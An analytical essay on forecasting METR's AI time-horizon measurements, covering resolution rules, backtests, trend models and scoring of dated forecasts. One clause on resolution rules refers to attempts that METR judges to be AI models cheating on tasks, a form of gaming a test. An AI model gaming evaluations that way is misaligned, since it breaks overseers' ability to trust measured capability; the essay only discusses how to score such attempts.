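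METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results that Costa counts as substantive, so one change in its methods can affect most of the evidence at once. That includes the results people might use to check whether the change was reasonable.

### Fixing the version or following the latest one

The obvious solution is to specify the test version when making the forecast. The starting point and the outcome are then measured on the same tasks, so nobody wins or loses because METR added different ones. This works well for a forecast due within a few months if the threshold is well below the limit of what the suite can measure.

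Over a longer period, the fixed version may stop producing new results. METR's TH1 results end with models from November 2025, so a forecast tied to TH1 and due at the end of 2026 would have no new data to be scored against. One tied to TH1.1 would have data, but since May METR has considered values above 16 hours unreliable. Even before May, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest problems. After that, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thought it was impossible to tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real.

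Following the latest version avoids this problem, because METR builds new suites for models that are too capable for the old ones to measure. But the forecaster must then also predict METR's revisions. The estimates for all five 2025 models in the table above rose when METR introduced TH1.1, with a root mean square increase of 0.35 doublings. Nora, the invented forecaster whose predictive distribution had a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, would need to widen it to √(0.5² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.61 to allow for another revision of that size. A change in the kind of task, as in TH2, could require a much wider distribution.

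Another option is to forecast the ratio of two models' time horizons on the same suite. If a new suite doubles every time horizon, the ratio stays the same. But the ratio's stability depends heavily on the comparison model. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 5.2 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on TH1 and 5.3 times on TH1.1, while its ratio to GPT-5 fell from 2.1 to 1.5 because GPT-5's time horizon rose so much. Averaging over several comparison models would be safer.

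Forecasting the doubling time similarly protects against some errors. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. New tasks had a larger effect, with TH1.1 shortening the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

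For a forecast due in a year or more, I would name the current version of the test and state in advance when a successor would replace it. I would also set a date after which corrections no longer affect the score. Otherwise, a forecast like the one about Opus 4.5 and five hours could be reopened whenever METR finds an error.

### The other clauses of a resolution rule

A rule should state the reliability level, even if a reader could guess it. Opus 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes on TH1, according to The Decoder. Its 50% time horizon was almost 11 times as long, compared with four to six times for earlier models. One of the Manifold questions sets a threshold of 3 hours at 80%, which would correspond to about 32 hours at 50% using Opus 4.5's ratio, but 12 to 18 hours using the earlier models' ratios. Because the ratio varies this much, nobody should settle a question about one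 level by converting a result from the other.

For *cheating*, the rule can either count every attempt that METR judges to be cheating as a failure or follow whatever METR does for its headline figure. Counting them all as failures is stricter, but it works only if METR publishes a figure calculated that way. Using the headline figure nearly always gives an answer, but METR could change how it treats cheating before the forecast falls due. A rule can combine the two by using the stricter figure if METR publishes it and the headline figure otherwise.

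METR tries each model on a small set of tasks and then picks a suitable harness from several, including ones made by AI companies. It is therefore more practical for the *harness* clause to accept METR's choice than to require a single harness, which would rule out many of its results. The clause still matters when a result is near the threshold. When METR ran the TH1 tasks with two harnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 minutes with Inspect. Chance may explain much of that gap, since three models had almost identical results with both harnesses on the new tasks.

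The measured rate of progress can also depend on whether unreleased models are included. In November 2026, METR published a separate report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that progress on Anthropic's index of test scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. An earlier Anthropic document had put the speed-up at 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that the public models' scores alone could still be explained by one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models' scores rule this out.

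Outsiders could rarely check forecasts that covered internal models. For example, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Forecasts about public models are less informative about the true state of AI, but people can agree on whether they came true.

The rule also has to cover lower bounds, such as METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which leaves a question about 24 hours open. The newsletter *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described the model as completing some tasks of roughly 16 hours. A reader could mistake that for an estimate of 16 hours and resolve the 24-hour question as "no".

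Finally, METR may *publish no usable number*. In September 2026, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, using five tasks over ten working days (METR, 2026). Five tasks can show a good deal about a model, but they are too few to calculate a time horizon comparable with those on the chart.

If METR publishes no number, the rule could resolve the forecast as "no" or void it. Resolving it as "no" penalizes a forecaster who was right about AI but wrong about METR's publishing plans. Voiding seems fairer, but it can distort the record, because the strongest models are the hardest to measure. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 50% chance to results above 40 hours on many independent questions. If METR publishes a number 90% of the time when the true value is lower and 30% of the time when it is higher, only 25% of the settled questions will come out above 40 hours, and the forecaster will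 look far too optimistic despite being well calibrated. Asking separately for the probability that METR will publish a usable number, as in the poll of METR's staff, at least makes the problem visible.

With all these clauses, a forecast for the end of 2027 might read as follows, where X is the threshold:

> "This question resolves as 'yes' if, by 28 February 2028, METR has published a 50% time horizon of at least X hours for a model released to the public by 31 December 2027. The figure must come from TH2 or, if METR has stopped using TH2 for new models, from the suite METR names as its successor. It must count attempts that METR judges to be cheating as failures; if METR publishes no such figure, its headline figure is used. METR chooses the harness. A lower bound counts only if it is X hours or more. The question resolves as 'no' if METR has published usable figures and none of them reaches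 X. If it has published none, the question is void. Corrections after 28 February 2028 do not count."

This wording is much longer than "AI will reach X hours by the end of 2027", and it still needs a judge. If METR replaced TH2 with separate suites for coding and judgement, for example, someone would have to decide which of them, if either, was the successor.

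## Extrapolated trends tested on past data

Nobody can score a trend forecast for 2027 yet, but a backtest shows how well the same method would have predicted past results. The forecaster picks a cutoff date, uses the results before it to predict the results after it, then usually moves the cutoff forward and repeats.

METR's figures allow a small backtest. On TH1.1, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in February 2025. That is 4.1 doublings in 713 days, or one every 174 days. GPT-5 came out 164 days later, so the trend predicts a time horizon of 60 × 2^(164/174) ≈ 115 minutes. METR measured 214 minutes, which is 0.9 doublings above the forecast. If the cutoff is moved to August 2025 to include GPT-5, the doubling time since GPT-4 drops to 148 days. The forecast for Claude Opus 4.5, released 109 days after GPT-5, is then 357 minutes.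 METR measured 320 minutes, which is 0.16 doublings below the forecast.

This test uses information that a forecaster in February 2025 would not have had. METR put TH1.1 together after all these models had come out, so only TH1 was available then. On TH1, the same steps give a doubling time of 211 days and a forecast of 96 minutes for GPT-5, against a measured 138 minutes. This reduces the error from 0.9 doublings to 0.5. The choice of GPT-4 as the starting point is also open to hindsight, because anyone making it today knows GPT-5's result.

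Test designers can limit hindsight when the forecaster is a computer program. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes 287 questions posed at past dates, which AI agents research using only material published before each date. The designers can also generate questions for newer dates, so that the answers aren't in a model's training data. But a person who designs a trend method already knows what happened, so a backtest is better at exposing bad methods than at confirming good ones.

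### How errors grow with distance

One short series isn't enough to measure how quickly a trend forecast goes wrong. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond therefore pooled the cost records of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. For each of many past dates, they estimated the trend from the five yearly changes before it and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

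Their model is a *random walk with drift*:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is random noise with standard deviation K. The usual alternative is a straight line with noise e(t) around it, y(t) = y₀ + μt + e(t). In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so an unusually good year shifts every later forecast, whereas on the straight line it has no effect on the next year.

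If we know K and estimate the drift from m years of data, the standard deviation of the error τ years ahead is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the accumulation of new noise, and the second from error in the estimated drift. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. With K = 0.5 doublings and five years of data, the error has a standard deviation of 0.55 doublings after one year, 0.84 after two, 1.6 after five and 2.7 after ten. In practice K is also estimated, which increases the expected squared error, measured relative to the estimated K, by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), or two for m = 5.

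In the backtests, errors grew much as the formula predicts as forecasts looked further ahead, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent noise would produce. Farmer and Lafond could reproduce these larger errors by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. Actual progress was slightly slower than forecast over long periods, though chance could explain the difference for forecasts of up to 11 years.

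This study also relied on some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster with only part of the record couldn't have known which ones to drop. The results therefore describe trends that did continue in the right direction, which a new trend may not do.

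The model is still useful for deciding when a result is off trend. With a one-year standard deviation of 0.55 doublings, about 80% of results should fall within 0.7 doublings of the forecast, so a time horizon 60% above the forecast would be unremarkable. The true standard deviation could well be larger, because Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more erratic, and METR's time horizon has grown faster than any technology in their data. The fastest of those was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every 10 months, with yearly noise equivalent to 1.2 halvings.

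Several models in a row above the old line are also weaker evidence of faster growth than they appear. In a random walk, a single jump lifts every later model by the same amount, even if growth then returns to its old rate. We can only tell whether the growth rate has changed from the gains between successive leading models, and there are few of those.

Extrapolating from a measure other than time may not make forecasts much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

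### Forecasting test scores for early 2026

AI researchers have used backtests to choose between forecasting methods. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting the test scores of the best models. Each starts from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Two methods convert that directly into a score with an S-shaped curve. The other four first predict a general measure of ability and then convert the ability into a score:

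ability = c × input + d, then score = σ(e × ability + f)

The researchers tried two measures of ability. *PC-1* is a single number that summarizes a model's results on many tests, and *Elo* is a rating calculated from people's choices between pairs of anonymous answers. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for the leading models in percentage points.

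| Route to the score | From computing power | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues chose the method that combines release date with Elo. It had the second-lowest error, but Elo ratings were available for nearly all the leading models. Because they chose it partly for its low error, its measured error of 9.5 points is probably slightly too low. Some of the test periods were also only two months long, while the forecasts they made in February 2025 reached eleven months ahead. The backtest covered tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, whereas the forecasts were for AI agents that use tools.

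They made two forecasts for January 2026, a low one for models in their own simple harness and a high one for models in the best publicly reported harnesses. The harness makes a big difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

| Test | Low forecast, January 2026 | High forecast, January 2026 | Date for a strong score (95% interval) |
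|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | none | 1, the expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench apply to the high forecasts. The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified is the easiest to check, because companies routinely publish that score. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast for January was about six points higher, a smaller error than was typical in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, because their method did not account for the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

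Scoring the low forecasts would require running the models of January 2026 in the original harness, with its three tools and its limits of 50 messages and two million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). The range for RE-Bench spans nearly eight years, so almost any outcome would fit it.

### The start date decides the answer

Pimpale and colleagues had to choose among six methods. With time horizons, the choice of years matters as much as the choice of method. METR's January 2026 table gives a doubling time for each of three periods, and the last column shows the horizon each would produce after one year, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

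| Data since | Doubling time | One year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

All three calculations include the same recent models, yet the highest projection is almost five times the lowest. The statistical intervals don't capture this spread. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which translates into a projection of 26 to 57 hours. The other two projections fall outside that range because the interval reflects uncertainty about the tasks but not about the choice of start date.

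Other estimates use different time windows. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. In January 2026, a main author of the time-horizon paper, writing for METR, mentioned a sixfold rise in nine months, or a doubling every three and a half months.

Farmer and Lafond found that using more years of data, up to the 16 they could test, made forecasts more accurate. This is to be expected if the growth rate stays the same, but if it has changed, the older data are misleading. A short window avoids them but leaves few data points. METR's first suggestion that growth had sped up in 2024 rested on only six, according to *METR Time Horizons*. According to the same post, the faster growth may be temporary and will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement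 learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a large share of companies' computing budgets and can no longer expand so quickly.

The random-walk model gives a rough idea of whether noise could explain the gap. A drift estimated from m years has a standard error of K/√m. If K were as large as one doubling a year, two years of data would give a standard error of 0.7 doublings a year. The doubling times since 2019 and since 2024 correspond to 1.9 and 4.1 doublings a year, a difference of about three standard errors, so noise alone is unlikely to explain it. But people picked 2024 because growth looked faster from then on, which makes the difference seem more surprising than it is. Part of the difference also comes from the switch to TH1.1.

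Second-hand reports allow an early check on the three projections. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account of METR's November update in which GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Astra came out in early September, nine months after Opus 4.5, when the three projections had reached about 14, 24 and 49 hours. If a work week means a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, the result is closest to the 49-hour projection. It is closer still to the 37 hours projected from the data since 2023, but that projection is for a later date. If the measurement could be off by a factor of two either way, it counts against the trend since 2019 but can't distinguish between the other two. The measurement also includes the new TH2 tasks, which could have raised or lowered the figure.

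Comparisons of speed have the same weakness. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR warned, as Infobae reports, that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves by how well they would have predicted later results. Epoch AI used four measures: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many tests), an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. It then backtested every curve, moving the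 cutoff forward one observation at a time. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Recent training may have helped less there because the test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

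The winning curve also shows how hindsight can enter a careful backtest. The first cutoff for METR's data was January 2024, but OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, the first reasoning model, until that September, so nobody forecasting at the cutoff could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models. Epoch AI added this option knowing that those models had turned out to matter. Hindsight is less of a problem for the finding that a single straight line did worse, since several other accelerating curves also beat it.

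Although those curves are similar over the past data, the pair of lines implies a faster but steady pace in future, while the hyperbola implies a pace that keeps increasing. Results since then are closer to a steady pace, at least on Epoch's index. A report on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the rise as 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's own figures.

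### Exponential growth or an S-curve

All eight of Epoch AI's curves keep rising. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one that levels off to the TH1 results of 15 leading models:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

This curve starts out like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling, γ. It is steepest at its *inflection point*, where h is half of γ. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. They concluded that a plateau was at least as plausible as continued exponential growth.

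That plateau was no higher than about 260 minutes, or 4.3 hours. The curve's mean squared error was 27.4 (in minutes squared), so it can't have missed any of the 15 models by more than √(15 × 27.4) ≈ 20 minutes. Grok 4, released just after the inflection point, had a time horizon of 109 minutes. The curve was therefore no higher than about 129 minutes at the inflection point, and its plateau is twice that height.

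Ge and colleagues' data ended in November 2025 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 173 minutes. The table compares their curve with three other extrapolations from that model. One is a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the other two use METR's TH1 doubling times since 2019 and since 2024.

| Curve | February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |
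|---|---|---|
| S-curve | at most 4.3 hours | at most 4.3 hours |
| Straight line in minutes | 3.4 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 3.8 hours | 8 hours |
| Doubling every 109 days | 4.7 hours | 18 hours |
| Measured, on later task suites | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | about a work week |

All four forecasts were too low in February, and they were too close together to tell from Opus 4.6's result which shape was right. By September they had spread out, and the S-curve and the straight line were furthest from the result. The change of task suite accounts for some of the gap, but the largest increase in time horizon from the move to TH1.1 was only 55%, for GPT-5. The seven-month doubling time was also far too slow.

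A warning was available before the preprint appeared on 9 February. According to METR's log, it had added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December, and the model's 289 minutes on TH1 were already above the S-curve's ceiling. (The 95% interval began at 110 minutes, so that result alone wasn't decisive.)

Ge and colleagues' fitting method helps explain the early inflection point. They minimized squared errors in minutes, while METR fits its trend to the logarithms of time horizons. In minutes, misestimating GPT-5's time horizon by half an hour adds 900 to the sum of squared errors, but overestimating GPT-2's two seconds a hundredfold adds only about 11. The fitted curve therefore mostly reflects 2024 and 2025, when the gains in minutes happened to be fairly even. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing errors across curves fitted in different ways isn't fair, and that they measured all their errors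 on the same data they used to fit the curves.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate curve, which multiplies an S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. There is no sign of flattening so far, since Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months as of November. But the curve assumes no new breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they don't define what would count as one, so a defender could say that one has happened and the assumption no longer holds.

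Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a list of growth trends that people wrongly expected to flatten. That is a little harsh, since the paper's stated goal was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer "a rigorous forecast of our own". But the paper does extend its curve to 2029, and the full title of the conference version, *Position*, states flatly that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

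METR's objection to S-curves is that early data can't locate the ceiling. Well before the inflection point t₀, an S-curve with ceiling γ and growth rate k is almost exactly

γ × e^(k(t − t₀))

Doubling the ceiling γ and moving t₀ later by one doubling time leaves this expression unchanged. While growth still looks exponential, a ceiling of 10 hours therefore fits the data about as well as one of 10,000 hours. The data also can't rule out a ceiling, so a good exponential fit is weak evidence of when growth will slow.

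Astral Codex Ten suggests that forecasters who don't know what causes a trend should assume it is as likely as not to last as long again as it has so far. The chance that a trend that is a years old ends within x years is then x/(a + x). Counted from 2019, the AI trend is seven years old and has a 22% chance of ending within two years. But if the present trend began with the faster growth of 2024, it is two years old and the chance is 50%.

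## Dated forecasts of the time horizon and what happened

It helps to judge separately whether a forecast of the time horizon was right that exponential growth would continue, right about the rate and right about the level, because it can be right about one and wrong about another. Suppose someone says that the time horizon will double every six months from 5 hours, and it doubles every four. They were right that growth would be exponential but wrong about the rate, and after a year their level is wrong too, at 20 hours instead of 40. If they had mistakenly started from 10 hours, they would have got that level right by luck.

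The latest figures to check against are in METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues. Faisal's second-hand account of it gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and puts GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at about a work week (40 hours, assuming this is the 50% time horizon). Naam cites a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models, by Benjamin Todd, founder of the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal index of test scores instead of measuring it, so it is only a rough check on METR's figure.

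### The seven-month trend of March 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months, the trend Kwa and colleagues reported, it would have reached 60 × 2^(13/7) ≈ 217 minutes, or 3.6 hours, thirteen months later. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview at about that time and reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". Growth from 1 hour to 16 in thirteen months requires a doubling every 3.25 months.

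| Model | Months after February 2025 | Seven-month trend | METR's figure | Doublings above the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 | 1.8 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 3.3 hours | 12 hours | 1.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 13 | 3.6 hours | at least 16 hours | at least 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19 | 6.6 hours | about 40 hours | 2.6 |

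METR's figures come from successive versions of its task suite, but the move to TH1.1 added at most about 0.6 doublings to a leading model's time horizon, so it can't explain most of the gap. The main error was in the predicted growth rate, because the gap kept growing, though more slowly after February 2026. If AI had made one big jump and then gone back to doubling every seven months, the gap would have stayed the same size after the jump.

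The forecast missed by more than the paper's stated uncertainty allows. Even the fastest doubling time in the revised paper's 95% interval, 166 days, gives a time horizon of only 11 hours by September 2026. The interval expressed METR's uncertainty about the past growth rate, and that rate then changed.

Kwa and colleagues' abstract says that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024", and METR mentioned at the time that the recent doubling time might be three to five months. Over the 19 months to September 2026, doubling times of three and five months give horizons of 81 and 14 hours, and Astra's 40 hours falls between them. But METR had few recent models to go on. When the researchers left out the shortest tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was also within 11% of the long-run rate, which was a decent reason to keep seven months as the main estimate. METR deserves a little credit for mentioning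 the faster trend, though it would deserve much more if it had given that trend a probability.

METR's broader range of one to four doublings a year has held so far. An increase from 1 hour to 40 hours in 19 months is 5.3 doublings, or 3.4 a year.

News reports have since misstated METR's original forecast. Newsroom America and Faisal both describe the original chart as showing a doubling every four months. A reader who relied on them would think that METR had the rate nearly right in 2025 and that progress had continued at the same speed since.

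In January 2026, METR (2026) still put the time horizon's doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, close to the original seven months. That average combined years of slower growth with two years of much faster growth. It summarised the whole period fairly well but was a poor guide to the following year.

METR's extrapolation to month-long tasks (167 hours between late 2028 and early 2031), which the paper called naive, is still unresolved. The time horizon needs 2.1 more doublings to get from 40 hours in September 2026 to 167 hours. At 3.6 months each, that would take until April 2027. Even if growth slowed again to one doubling every seven months, it would take until about November 2027, almost a year before the range begins. For the forecast to come true, the doubling time would have to lengthen to about a year, starting now. The forecast will probably prove too late, as the short-range trend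 did.

### Two forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. As she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher because growth might have sped up.

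These three numbers fit a bell curve on a scale of doublings, with a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings. The curve implies a 76% chance of more than 16 hours, a 31% chance of more than 32, and a less than 1% chance of more than 100, although she might have given that last outcome a higher probability if asked.

On 5 March Cotra wrote that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". METR had by then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Lee quotes a warning from METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra didn't take the number literally either, and gave more weight to what the model had done. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably.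 AI agents given very precise specifications had also written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months.

She no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after another ten months of progress. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

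It was good practice to say this publicly, but the January forecast is still the one to score. The March guess was easier to make because she could use the result for Opus 4.6. If forecasters could replace their old numbers whenever new results came in, nearly all of them would look accurate by 30 December. We can also score the March guess as a separate, later forecast, but that is harder because "over 100 hours" has no upper limit and she attached no probability to it.

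Her statement that the January forecast was too low was a prediction, since ten months of the year remained. It looks only half right so far. Against a result of 40 hours, the January median was 0.7 doublings too low, and the result is at her 80th percentile. The March guess was at least 1.3 doublings too high. The January forecast would get a CRPS of 0.44 doublings, compared with 0.62 for a forecast of the same width centred on 20 hours. Raising the trend's figure from 20 to 24 hours therefore gave her forecast a skill of about 0.3 over continuing the trend.

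This could change before the forecast falls due. Astra is a September model, and if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best model at the end of December would have a time horizon of about 85 hours. Cotra's January curve put the chance of a result that high below 2%. The March guess, taken as 100 hours, will be closer than the January forecast if the result is above 49 hours. Cotra was forecasting the best time horizon "by the end of 2026", and it is unclear whether METR must have published the result by then.

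In the informal poll of late 2025 described earlier, METR's staff gave a 68% chance of a time horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance of one above 32 hours. About half of those polled were technical researchers. The staff's answers imply a median a little above 20 hours, at a time when the longest measured time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. One reader correctly thought this was far above the trend. Reaching 20 hours in thirteen months required a doubling every 4.5 months, while METR's published trend of doubling every seven months gave less than 10 hours.

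If METR's central estimate for Astra is 40 hours, both thresholds have been passed. The 68% forecast then gets a Brier score of 0.10 and the 29% forecast gets 0.50. Their average of 0.30 is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to both. But both questions are about the same number, so the two scores reflect a single error, which is that the staff's median was about one doubling too low. The staff were still much closer than anyone who had relied on METR's headline trend.

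The poll was conditional on the question resolving at all, and the staff thought there was about a 60% chance that it would. That condition looks likely to be met, since METR has published new figures. Someone could still argue that a time horizon measured partly on open-ended tasks isn't analogous to the 2025 one.

### The slowdown that has yet to appear

In early 2026, a LessWrong post about TH1.1 forecast a slowdown. Its author took the recent doubling time to be about 3.5 months and guessed that growth would start to slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. A chart in the post showed the return by the end of 2026, so the forecast date is slightly unclear. The author gave no probability or range and added that progress might speed up instead.

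Any burst of faster growth would be temporary because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly, but the author pointed out that it would still have lasting effects. After two years, a time horizon that doubled every 3.5 months would be about ten times as long as one that doubled every seven months, and the lead would remain after growth slowed.

There was no clear slowdown by November. On the TH1 tasks, METR had estimated a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days (3.6 months), the same as Faisal's figure for the new update. Its estimate on TH1.1 was 89 days, so comparing with that suite would suggest a slight slowdown. A doubling time fitted to several years of models would barely change if the trend had shifted only in the last few months.

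The individual results from 2026 are too uncertain to settle the question either. The time horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours for Astra in September, or one doubling every four months. But METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true figure was 5.3 hours, the doubling time was 2.4 months, and if it was 66 hours, there was no growth.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also bears on the reason the author gave. This report, described earlier, found that the company's progress was nearly twice as fast as before. As Infobae reports, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not contribute to the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though it thought the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also saw no evidence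 of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

If METR is right, the gains from AI-assisted research could make up for slower growth in reinforcement learning. The LessWrong author had expected AI to double the speed of companies' research only when models had time horizons of about six months, in early 2028. Anthropic seems to have come close to that doubling when the best public models had time horizons of about a week. However, METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the published report had several plausible interpretations. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Spending can't keep accelerating forever, so on their account a slowdown remains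 quite possible.

The end of 2027 will be a much better test. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 870 hours by then, and one of seven months gives about 195. Those are 2.2 doublings apart, enough to distinguish the two rates even with fairly noisy measurements. The test requires METR to have tasks that long.

### Seventeen weeks by October 2028

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) contains the most distant of these forecasts that names a single value. In December 2025 it projected a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Its method combines results from many tests rather than extending METR's line directly, so the series can continue after a test becomes too easy and drops out.

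They used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests, and assumed that

score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply the test separates models of different capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together places every model and test on one scale, even if two models never took the same test. GPT-5 came out at 2.65 and the original GPT-4 at 1.60. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

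To turn capability into a time horizon, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to a random 60% of the models METR had measured and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives 181 minutes, between METR's figures of 138 on TH1 and 214 on TH1.1. The fit was good (R² = 0.85), considering that most of the tests have nothing to do with task length. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, which means a doubling about every four months. (The main text says five months, but a footnote works it out as four.)

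Ho and colleagues don't say whether the 17 weeks in their answer are working weeks or calendar weeks. Seventeen working weeks of 40 hours are 680 hours, and 17 calendar weeks of 168 hours are 2,856, about two doublings more. The trend reaches a capability of around 4.4 by October 2028, and at that level their formula gives roughly 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks or 11 calendar weeks. They therefore seem to have meant calendar weeks, although neither reading gives exactly 17. METR counts a month as 167 hours of work, so a reader who compares the two forecasts could easily assume working weeks.

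Whether the forecast is judged correct could depend on whether its weeks are calendar weeks or working weeks. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from Astra's 40 hours, it will reach about 4,900 hours in October 2028. That is 29 calendar weeks, just inside the forecast's interval, or 123 working weeks, far above it. If the doubling time returns to seven months, the horizon will be about 475 hours, which is inside the interval in either unit.

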